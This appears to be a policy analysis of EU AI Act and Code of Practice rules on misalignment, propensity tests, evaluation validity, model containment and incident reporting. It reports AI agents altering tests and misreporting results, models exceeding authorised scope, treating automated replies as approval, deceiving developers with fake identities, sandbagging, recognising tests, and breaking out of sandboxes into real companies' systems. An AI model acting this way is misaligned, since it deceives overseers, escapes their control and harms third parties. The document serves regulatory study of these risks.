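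Signatories can't judge whether a risk is acceptable by the tiers alone. They must also take account of what they learned from identifying and analysing the risk, so they can't simply ignore a bad result in a propensity test, but they have no result to consider if they didn't run one.

The Code's lighter treatment of models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model creates a similar incentive. To qualify, a model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and have no known differences, for example in propensities, that would materially increase the risk. Because only known differences count, a developer that hasn't compared the two models' propensities can still meet the second condition.

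Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safeguards for unacceptable risks, several of which address misalignment. A developer might filter out training data that could teach a model to misrepresent its own reasoning, retrain the model to behave differently, or defend against its ability to undermine other safeguards. Developers may use other safeguards instead, provided they work.

Finally, Measure 7.1 requires signatories to describe to the AI Office how they intend the model to operate. This *model specification* covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and what it should refuse to do. Signatories must also describe the model's propensities. An official can therefore compare the model's intended behaviour with its reported behaviour, which is more than the high-risk rules provide for the CV tool. But the Code doesn't expressly require signatories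 to report how often the model departs from its specification.

### A coding agent that alters its tests

A coding agent asked to repair a billing program that fails 3 of its 40 automatic tests might instead rewrite those 3 tests to expect the wrong totals, then report that all 40 pass. This is reward hacking, and cheating in tests is not rare. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to its summary of its work.

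If Article 55 applies to the underlying model and its developer signed the Code, the developer must consider misalignment with human intent as a possible cause of systemic risk. The agent's behaviour is a clear example of such misalignment, but one wrong bill isn't a systemic risk, so the developer could reasonably end its analysis there.

It would be harder to stop there if the developer also used the agent to write the software that tests its next model. An agent that edits tests so that they pass could then hide faults in its successor, which could plausibly lead to loss of control. The AI Office will probably learn about this use, because signatories must report how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

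This case is fairly easy to evaluate. The developer could give the agent 1,000 programming tasks, including some that it can't complete honestly, and compare the test files before and after each task. If the developer considers the results relevant to a systemic risk, it must report them to the AI Office, with at least five random samples of what the agent did.

Tiers based on the length of the job are less helpful because they do not reflect how often the agent alters its tests. If two versions of the agent can both do programming jobs that take an expert a day, they fall in the same tier, even if one alters its tests in 1 per cent of tasks and the other in 20 per cent.

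The developer could make the test files read-only, but the agent might then write billing code that detects the test cases and returns the expected totals only for those. The developer could also penalise cheating in further training. If the penalty depends on a checker detecting the cheating, though, training may favour forms that the checker misses. The Code requires signatories to report limitations, and its example is a related problem, in which training on bad behaviour makes later instances harder to identify.

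If the developer's specification contained the rule "never change a test without permission", the AI Office could show that the agent broke it. To require a remedy, the Office would still have to connect the violation to a systemic risk.

### Reasons to put capability first

The Act gives the Code's drafters a legal reason to define tiers by capability. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a tier based only on behaviour might go beyond what Article 55 covers.

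There is also a practical reason. Let *p* be the share of runs in which a model attempts something forbidden, and *c* the share of those attempts that succeed. Then

share of runs with a completed violation = *p* × *c*

If a model's attempts at harm almost never succeed (*c* is close to zero), its propensity to make them (*p*) hardly matters. A model that tries to disable its monitor in half of all runs but succeeds in only 1 attempt in 10,000 will disable it in 1 run in 20,000. A developer can therefore rule out a lot of harm from weak models without knowing their propensities.

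Propensities are also less stable than capabilities, because a change in instructions can alter what a model does without altering what it can do. If the law required a propensity score, a developer could choose test situations in which its model behaves well, then use the score to argue for weaker safeguards. That could leave people less safe than a rule that assumes a model might do any harm it is capable of.

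### Reasons to make propensities compulsory

The same formula supports the opposite conclusion for stronger models, because as *c* approaches 1, the number of violations depends almost entirely on *p*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were defending the network. Still, a tier based on this test would separate Sol from the two Astra models but not the Astra models from each other, however differently they behave.

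The current wording also lets developers choose when to count propensities. A developer might include them in a tier's definition to keep a well-behaved model out of that tier, and omit them when the results are poor. A flattering score is therefore a risk under the optional rule too.

These arguments matter only if someone can measure propensities well enough. The first large public test of propensities produced useful figures, but they need careful interpretation.

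### Whether GPT-6 Astra stays within scope

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI used a simulation to test whether the model would attack targets outside the scope of a security exercise. AISI looked specifically for *supply chain attacks*, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people's programs depend on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

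Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. Unclear instructions don't fully explain this behaviour. AISI also tried a clearer version, which limited the exercise to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A test that counted only requests for permission would have ranked Astra as the best behaved of the three models.

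The headline figures also mix propensity with skill, because an attack counts only if the model completes it. If, hypothetically, Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 20 per cent, the figures would mean that both models attempted an attack in about 32 per cent of runs. AISI did find that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities generally at a higher rate than Sol, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. But a regulator measuring propensity should ask for separate figures for attempts and completed attacks.

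By contrast, OpenAI's own safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), found Astra better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out independent findings that cast doubt on these results. The system card does describe independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply chain attacks.

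Both results may be correct. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas in a hacking exercise it is told to attack something and has to stay within scope while doing so. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected that it was in a simulation. A law that only required developers to measure whether a model stays in scope would let them test it on coding tasks instead of hacking exercises.

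AISI's tests show why the cause of a violation matters. In an earlier exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions against real targets on the internet. OpenAI says that the instructions identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, while AISI had enabled internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks, so the agents' actions count as misaligned behaviour. But if the instructions were unclear, better ones might prevent some repeats. In AISI's rewritten test, Astra sometimes attacked even after clearer instructions, which suggests it needs retraining or stronger controls. The Code's phrase "misalignment with human intent" covers both cases and doesn't help a developer choose between these remedies.

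### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of a propensity result. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

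This is good evidence that a developer can measure propensities well enough to act on them. Capability tiers alone would probably not have led to the same decision, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra after concluding that it met the company's highest cyber threshold. Placing its successor in the same tier would have given OpenAI no new reason to stop.

A compulsory rule may still be necessary, even though OpenAI acted without one. OpenAI set its own standard and made the decision while under scrutiny for a series of incidents, including its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. A developer under less pressure could set a lower standard, or not test for this at all.

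The planned fix also raises the problem of choosing an objective again. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model, look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to encourage correct behaviour. If whoever scores the model misses some violations, this training could go wrong in the same way as penalising the coding agent for cheating.

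Treating propensities as optional was reasonable in 2025, but it now looks like a gap for the most capable models. A better rule would keep the capability tiers and add compulsory propensity tests, in situations that the developer doesn't choose alone. The results could raise a model's tier but not lower it. This would address the main objection to such tests, that developers would use good scores to justify weaker safeguards.

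The AI Office may be able to require some propensity testing without a new Code. Signatories have accepted that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, and that they should interpret the Code in light of its aim to assess and mitigate systemic risk. OpenAI now runs alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model. A competitor that ran no propensity tests on a similar model would have trouble calling its evaluations state of the art.

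### Goal misgeneralisation

An inspector would find the CV tool's fault by comparing its objective with its purpose. The same comparison would not reveal goal misgeneralisation, because in that case the objective is correct.

An AI agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. For example, developers might reward a coding agent only after experienced programmers confirm that its program does what the user wanted. If every training task comes with correct automatic tests, doing what the user wants and making the tests pass always lead to the same actions, so training gives the agent no reason to learn one goal rather than the other. The difference appears only when a user supplies a faulty test. An agent that had learned to do what users want would point out the mistake, while one that had learned to make tests pass would break working code to satisfy the test.

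More testing of the same kind may not help. If 1 task in 1,000 contains a faulty test, a developer who tries 500 tasks has about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one faulty task. If the developer draws the tasks from a collection with no faulty tests, the chance is zero no matter how many it tries.

Neither the AI Act nor the Code names this problem. Article 9 covers reasonably foreseeable risks, but a provider can easily fail to foresee a wrong goal if the system behaves correctly in every test. Article 15's robustness duties fit better because the failure follows a change in conditions, but the remedies it lists, such as backups, would not correct a wrong goal. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and a general coding agent usually isn't one.

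The Code does more, at least for the most capable models. It treats misalignment as a possible source of systemic risk, whatever the cause, and open-ended testing might uncover a wrong goal. It also suggests documenting how a test environment differs from the real world, and lists *model organisms* (models built with a known flaw) as an example of an evaluation method. A developer could train an agent to pursue passing tests, then check whether its evaluations detect that goal.

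OpenAI has revised its report on GPT-6 Astra to identify which alignment evaluations it built after training. Such evaluations can help find misgeneralisation if they include situations unlike those in training. But OpenAI adds that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI has a similar reservation about its own method, which used information from earlier incidents. Help Net Security quotes AISI as calling the detection of failures not seen in any previous model "an urgent and open technical question".

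A law could still require developers to test models in situations chosen to differ from those in their training. No one can yet set a meaningful pass mark for such tests, but they would reveal some wrong goals before users encountered them.

### The five questions applied to objectives and behaviour

| Question | Goal misspecification | Reward hacking | Misalignment | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
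| Is it named? | Not as a problem, though high-risk documentation must state what a system optimises for | No | Yes, in the Code; recital 110 refers to alignment | No |
| Must someone assess it? | Only where it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, or could lead to systemic risk | Under the same conditions | Yes, as a possible cause of systemic risk, though propensity tests are arguably optional | Only through general duties, such as open-ended testing |
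| Must someone reduce it? | Only as far as those risks require | Only as far as those risks require | Only as far as systemic risk requires | Only as far as those risks require, and only once someone has found it |
| Is there a test with a pass mark? | No | No, although some kinds are easy to count | No official one; OpenAI applied its own to GPT-6.1 Astra | No, and researchers have no agreed test |
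| Can an authority enforce it? | From December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems; since August 2026 for systemic risks | From the same dates, if it can show a covered risk | Since August 2026 under Article 55, but the Code itself binds nobody | In principle from the same dates, but a breach would be very hard to prove |

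## Reliance of the rules on model evaluations

Most of the EU's duties on providers of the most capable models depend on test results. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory runs tests, called *evaluations*, to place its model in a risk tier and decide whether the model needs more safeguards before release. It then reports the results to the AI Office, which has few staff to repeat the tests. A flaw in the tests therefore weakens the risk tiering, the decision about safeguards and the report to the AI Office.

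If a developer's tests fail to reveal that a model can plan a large cyberattack, the developer places the model in too low a tier, judges the risk acceptable and adds no safeguards. The mistake can also affect later models, because the developer may use this one as the reference for treating new models as "similarly safe or safer", which reduces the testing they need.

Testing methods were unsettled when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) pointed out that the Act required evaluations although no standards existed for their quality. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) concluded that evaluations alone could not determine whether a model was safe. The Code's drafters addressed the lack of standards by defining what makes a test rigorous, but they could do less about the limits of evaluations themselves.

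### What signatories must do and what is only an example

Measure 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the main testing duty, and Appendix 3 gives the details. Many of the most concrete items are examples, so a signatory can use other methods.

| Subject | What signatories must do | What the Code gives as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Use state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing | Question sets, simulations, adversarial testing |
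| Internal validity | Make results as accurate as scientifically possible within the test | Large samples, repeated runs, keeping test questions out of the training data |
| External validity | Make results a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | Documenting how the test differs from real use |
| Reproducibility | Enable others to get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Peer review, giving the AI Office the test code |
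| Elicitation | Minimise the risk of understating the model's abilities or being deceived by it | More computing time, better tools, further training |
| Time for evaluators | Allow enough to do the work competently | 20 business days |
| Outside evaluators | Appoint qualified, independent ones, with two exceptions | Searching for them through a public call |

The requirements in Appendix 3 apply to the full assessment that a signatory must complete before releasing a model and repeat after certain later changes. Signatories also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, but those tests need not meet these requirements.

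Internal validity depends partly on sample size. Suppose a developer runs a model 100 times and the model never tries to leave its test environment. If the true rate of attempts were 3 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent runs would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 per cent. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 runs without an attempt. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the test, which limits its external validity.

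*Elicitation* means drawing out everything a model can do. When testing a model, signatories must at least match the skills of likely misusers and the tools that customers are expected to give it. If criminals could let a model attack a network 50 times, a test that allows one attempt will make the model look safer than it is. Signatories must also minimise the risk of *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test, but the Code doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

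The exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators are fairly wide. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than its reference model. It may also do without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

### Access to a model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Evaluators can read these steps for signs that a model has misunderstood a task or is planning to cheat.

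After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the written reasoning of both where it is available. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and they normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. The measure also mentions developers monitoring reasoning that outsiders can't see, but only as an example.

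Before a model's release, evaluators get access to its reasoning only "as appropriate". The firmer commitment starts once the model is on the market, when discovering a problem can still limit further harm but comes too late to prevent the release.

### How much testing developers report

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compared the elicitation methods of eight developers with the Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported methods such as extra computing time, software tools and repeated attempts, though OpenAI didn't specify in which tests it used some of its techniques. The Institute found no mention of elicitation methods for models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

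More developers reported outside testing, with five of the eight saying they had used external evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not mention any. The quality of this testing varied. OpenAI named nine outside testers of GPT-5, but one was Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI that might not count as independent under the Code. The longest continuous access any of them had was two to three weeks, less than the Code's example of 20 business days. xAI allowed more than five weeks, but neither it nor Google DeepMind named its evaluators.

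These comparisons measure what developers disclose publicly, so they can't show that a developer broke the Code. A signatory must report its evaluations to the AI Office and may publish much less. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Some of the models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, also came out before the Act's duties began in August 2025.

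The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers newer models and adds Mistral, a French developer. A panel of seven experts graded each company's risk assessment, including its outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received C+, Meta D+ and xAI D-. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral failed, and none of the four published details of tests for biological and chemical risks on the models the panel considered.

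Mistral has signed the Code, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. Meta has not, but it published its methods and results for biological, chemical and cyber tests of its Muse Spark model. So signing is a poor guide to what a developer tells the public. Whether Mistral told the AI Office more than it told the public depends partly on whether its model counts as one with systemic risk.

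### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even an outside evaluator with good access can fail to get a clear result. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can keep running.

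One way to write the relationship is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and β describes how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

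| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these results robust. Its tasks are unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. Two of the estimates are above that limit, and so is the upper part of the interval for the lowest estimate.

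To see how scoring can make such a difference, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent, so its time horizon is probably below 32 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is probably above 32 hours. If the tester discards the four attempts in which the model cheated, it has solved three out of six, which puts its horizon at about 32 hours.

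Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

How a developer scores cheating could decide which safeguards a model gets. If a risk tier began at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it on METR's standard method and above it on the other two. The Code doesn't specify how to score cheating, but it requires signatories to tell the AI Office how they scored their evaluations, so an official should be able to see which method a developer used. The official could argue that a result has to include all three figures to be "as accurate as scientifically possible", which seems a fair reading when they differ this much.

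METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided. That was probably a reasonable judgement, but it made an independent evaluation partly dependent on the developer's figures.

### Problems that better scoring would not solve

Some tests have become too easy to show whether a new model is more dangerous than earlier ones, because models already score close to the maximum. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all capture-the-flag cyber tests, in which a model solves planted security puzzles. When Anthropic decided whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, it relied on the trend in its models' capabilities and on a qualitative judgement by the officer responsible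 for its safety policy, rather than on its task-based tests. Outsiders can't easily reproduce that judgement, even if it is right. The Joint Research Centre says the available safety benchmarks are still in development for the four risks that every signatory must consider.

Good evaluation results may also be a poor guide to real-world use. Google DeepMind has called the gap between evaluations and real-world risk an "open question" and tried to address it with trials in a physical laboratory, because written tests poorly capture practical skill. It also changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations, although it described the changes. Elicitation can fail in unexpected ways. The same model did significantly worse on cyber tests in Deep Think, a mode designed for longer reasoning, so a developer that tested only this apparently stronger mode would have underestimated the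 model's cyber capabilities.

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they do in ordinary use. The Code lists this ability as a possible source of systemic risk, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. A model's written reasoning can help evaluators notice this, but OpenAI reported reduced *monitorability* for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that overseers can learn less about its behaviour from what it writes.

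METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. But if later models showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to hide it. METR thinks that a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine whether a model behaves better or conceals more, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

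Evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR's confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve its report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that evaluators may avoid harsh findings so that developers will invite them back. The Code requires evaluators to be free from a signatory's control, for example through contractual safeguards, but signatories still choose their evaluators. Illinois instead requires independent audits by law.

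### State-of-the-art duties and safety margins

Defenders of the Code can reply that it doesn't fix today's tests in place. Signatories must use evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. If researchers find a better way to detect sandbagging, signatories will have to adopt it even if the Code's text stays the same. This is an advantage over naming particular tests. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a well-known set of security puzzles, so a rule that required Cybench would now be of little use.

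Neither the Act nor the Code specifies who decides what counts as state of the art. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo written with Oxford researchers, argues that this should depend on validation by the wider expert community, not on what developers accept. Under its proposal, a method would have to be feasible, proportionate and open to independent checking. The AI Office, with help from its scientific panel, would assess new methods and keep a register of those that qualify. Until the Office sets up a similar process, a signatory can judge first whether its own tests are state of the art, and to challenge that judgement the Office has to show afterwards that they were outdated.

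A register wouldn't help where the best available test is still poor, because a developer could use that test and still not know whether its model is dangerous. METR's method was arguably close to the state of the art, but it produced no robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Code's other protection is the safety margin, which must allow for flawed tests as well as failed safeguards. Signatories must consider, for example, whether their tests failed to draw out a model's abilities and how accurate similar assessments have been. Suppose a risk tier begins at 30 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, is well below that, but its confidence interval extends to 40 hours. A cautious developer would use the upper end of the interval and apply the stricter safeguards.

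A margin works less well when the uncertainty is very large. When cheating attempts are discarded, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. A margin that covered this figure would put the model above almost any tier, whatever its real ability, while a smaller margin would be largely a guess. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but sets no minimum.

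Developers can still act cautiously without a precise figure. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and applied stronger protections anyway. The AI Office could reasonably expect the same of other signatories whose tests are inconclusive. This approach would be harder to apply to misaligned behaviour, because no protections are yet known to work against a model that hides its tendencies.

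### The five questions applied to the validity of tests

| Question | Article 55, for all providers of these models | The Code, for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Is it named? | Only through the requirement for standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools | Yes, including external validity and deception during tests |
| Must someone assess it? | Not expressly | Partly: signatories must ensure validity and report their methods, but most ways of checking it are examples |
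| Must someone reduce the problem? | Only through the duty to use suitable methods | Yes, by minimising understated abilities and deception, and by adding a safety margin |
| Is there a test with a pass mark? | No | No, and the 20 business days for evaluators are only an example |
| Can an authority enforce it? | Yes, since August 2026, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself | Only through Article 55, although the Office can ask signatories for more samples of test results |

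## Models in training, testing and internal use

The evaluations that EU rules depend on can cause harm. To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a developer may give it hacking tools, switch off its safeguards and tell it to attack a target. In several such tests in 2026, models broke into real organisations' computers instead of staying in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running tests.

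*Containment* means keeping a model within the computers, networks and permissions that its developer has chosen for it. Release makes little difference to this problem. An unreleased model may be harder to contain, because it can be more capable than anything on sale and its developer may not have finished its safeguards. However, product law mostly applies from when a company first supplies a product in the EU, known as "placing on the market".

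Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, lets its staff use it from June and releases it in December. If the model attacks another company during a test in July, one reading of the AI Act is that EU duties have applied since training began in January, and the other is that they don't apply until the release in December.

### The exclusion for research and testing

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Other EU law still applies, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, legal specialists think that the Act doesn't apply to the summer's incidents because of this exclusion.

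The exception for testing in real-world conditions probably does not cover an agent that attacks a real company during a test its developer meant to keep in a sandbox. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on its patients is one example. An authority could argue that the model's actual surroundings matter more than the developer's plans, but the definition makes that argument difficult.

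The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97 adds that the duties should not apply to a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lot of internal use would not meet these conditions. For example, if an unreleased model writes the code for the developer's chatbot, its work is arguably essential to a product. The developer could more easily argue that the duties don't apply to a model that only helps researchers plan experiments.

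### Duties from the start of training

The Act supports fairly well the Commission's view that the systemic-risk duties begin with the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and it requires adversarial testing, which should happen especially before release. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends.

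The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more explicit. Its signatories accept that they should manage systemic risk while developing a model, before they release it. They must run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, and they may continue developing it only if they judge its risks acceptable.

Sceptics can answer that a duty to test before release is only a condition of release. A toy maker must test a toy before selling it, but doesn't break toy safety law by failing to test a prototype it never sells. On this view, the developer in the example must complete its assessments by December, but a badly contained test in July is not itself a breach.

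Under this view, whether the July test was regulated would awkwardly depend on what the developer decided later. If the duties depend on release, they may never have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra, even though OpenAI shelved that model because of its behaviour.

The Code has a milder version of the same weakness. Signatories have to send the AI Office a report on a model, and normally have to do a full risk assessment, only before they put the model on the market. A model that a signatory uses only internally still gets the lighter tests, but it may never need a full assessment unless those tests or a serious incident give a reason for one.

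### Powers over unreleased models

The AI Office can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these measures achieve little if the model isn't available outside the company. Its powers to access and evaluate a model and to require safeguards would be more useful. For example, the Office could tell a developer to disconnect a test environment from the internet.

As Gori told Soares, it is unclear whether the Office is allowed to do this before release. One difficulty is that if a prototype isn't legally a general-purpose AI model under the definition above, its developer can argue that the Office has no power to evaluate it.

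The Office might have more success examining the models that the same company already sells. The Code can require a signatory to update its report on a released model after a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. If an unreleased model escapes, the Office could reasonably ask why a released model with much the same abilities and tendencies is still acceptable.

The Commission's test is whether an escape affects the EU market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example of one that does. Such an effect would be harder to prove if a model broke into a small American firm with no European customers. That may be one reason the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic which of their incidents occurred in Europe.

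### The definition of a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under Article 3, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
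- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four must already have happened. The list does not include losing control of a model or an escape from a sandbox.

Commitment 9 of the Code adds deadlines, which run from the day a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
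|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The initial report must describe the harm, the events that led to it and the signatory's response, as far as the signatory knows them. The signatory must then update the report at least every four weeks, and send a final version with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories also recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make them less reluctant to report.

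### Escapes that may not count

The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 3, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations. A signatory could therefore argue that a cybersecurity breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the Act's four harms. The AI Office could reply that the five-day deadline would then cover very little, and that a breach often damages property or exposes personal data, whose protection is a fundamental right in EU law. The Office would probably have the better argument if the breach were at a large company.

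The gap is clearer when a model copies itself to a rented server and does nothing else. Its developer has lost control of a copy, but nobody has died and no infrastructure has failed. The Code, unlike the Act, explicitly mentions this case. Meta has not signed the Code, so it could argue that it had nothing to report.

The Code defines a *near miss* as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. For example, an agent might leave its sandbox and reach a hospital's control system before an engineer stops it. The Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses. Signatories must consider them when identifying risks, and must mention any pattern of them when reporting a connected serious incident. If a near miss seriously weakens the case that a released model is safe, they must also update their report on that model. They have a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, and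 then five business days to send it to the AI Office. The AI Office might therefore learn of the near miss at the hospital months later or not at all.

The deadline also lets inattentive developers report later, because it runs from the day they become aware of an incident. Suppose an agent attacks a company on 1 March. A developer that notices the next day must report by 7 March. One that first reads the records on 20 April has until 25 April, 55 days after the attack. Signatories must keep track of incidents throughout a model's life, including by reading media reports and research papers, so a developer can't refuse to look. However, the Code defines post-market monitoring as starting at release, its methods for detecting incidents are mostly examples to consider, and it doesn't specify how closely a developer must watch its own tests.

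### The incidents of 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026. A provider that failed to report an incident in May or July 2026 could therefore have broken the rules without facing a fine at the time. The courts may have to settle whether a failure to report that continued after 2 August could lead to a fine.

The best known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to ECO, OpenAI's models were taking a test of their hacking abilities when more than 700 agents took part in breaking into the platform. Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. The attack fits the Code's five-day category well because it was a cyberattack on a real company.

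It is unclear whether the duties covered the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as an internal research model that it never released. If the duties apply only to released models, OpenAI did not have to report the incident. Under the Commission's interpretation, it probably did, because the model escaped and affected the EU market.

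The Commission heard about the attack despite the legal dispute. On 31 July, an official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public learned of them. Virkkunen later confirmed that they had also reported incidents as the Act requires. Without the dates of those reports, outsiders can't check whether the companies met the five-day deadline.

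Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed until it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. The review found that Claude models had entered the live systems of three organisations. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. Such unauthorised access could be a serious cybersecurity breach, in which case Anthropic had five days from discovering it to report it. If any of the models involved was already on the market, the research exclusion would be a weak defence, because it covers only testing before release.

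Google announced in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had apparently treated the systems as part of the test. Google has signed the Code, so the same five-day deadline would apply if the breaches were serious. It would apply despite the model's mistake because it depends on what happened to the companies.

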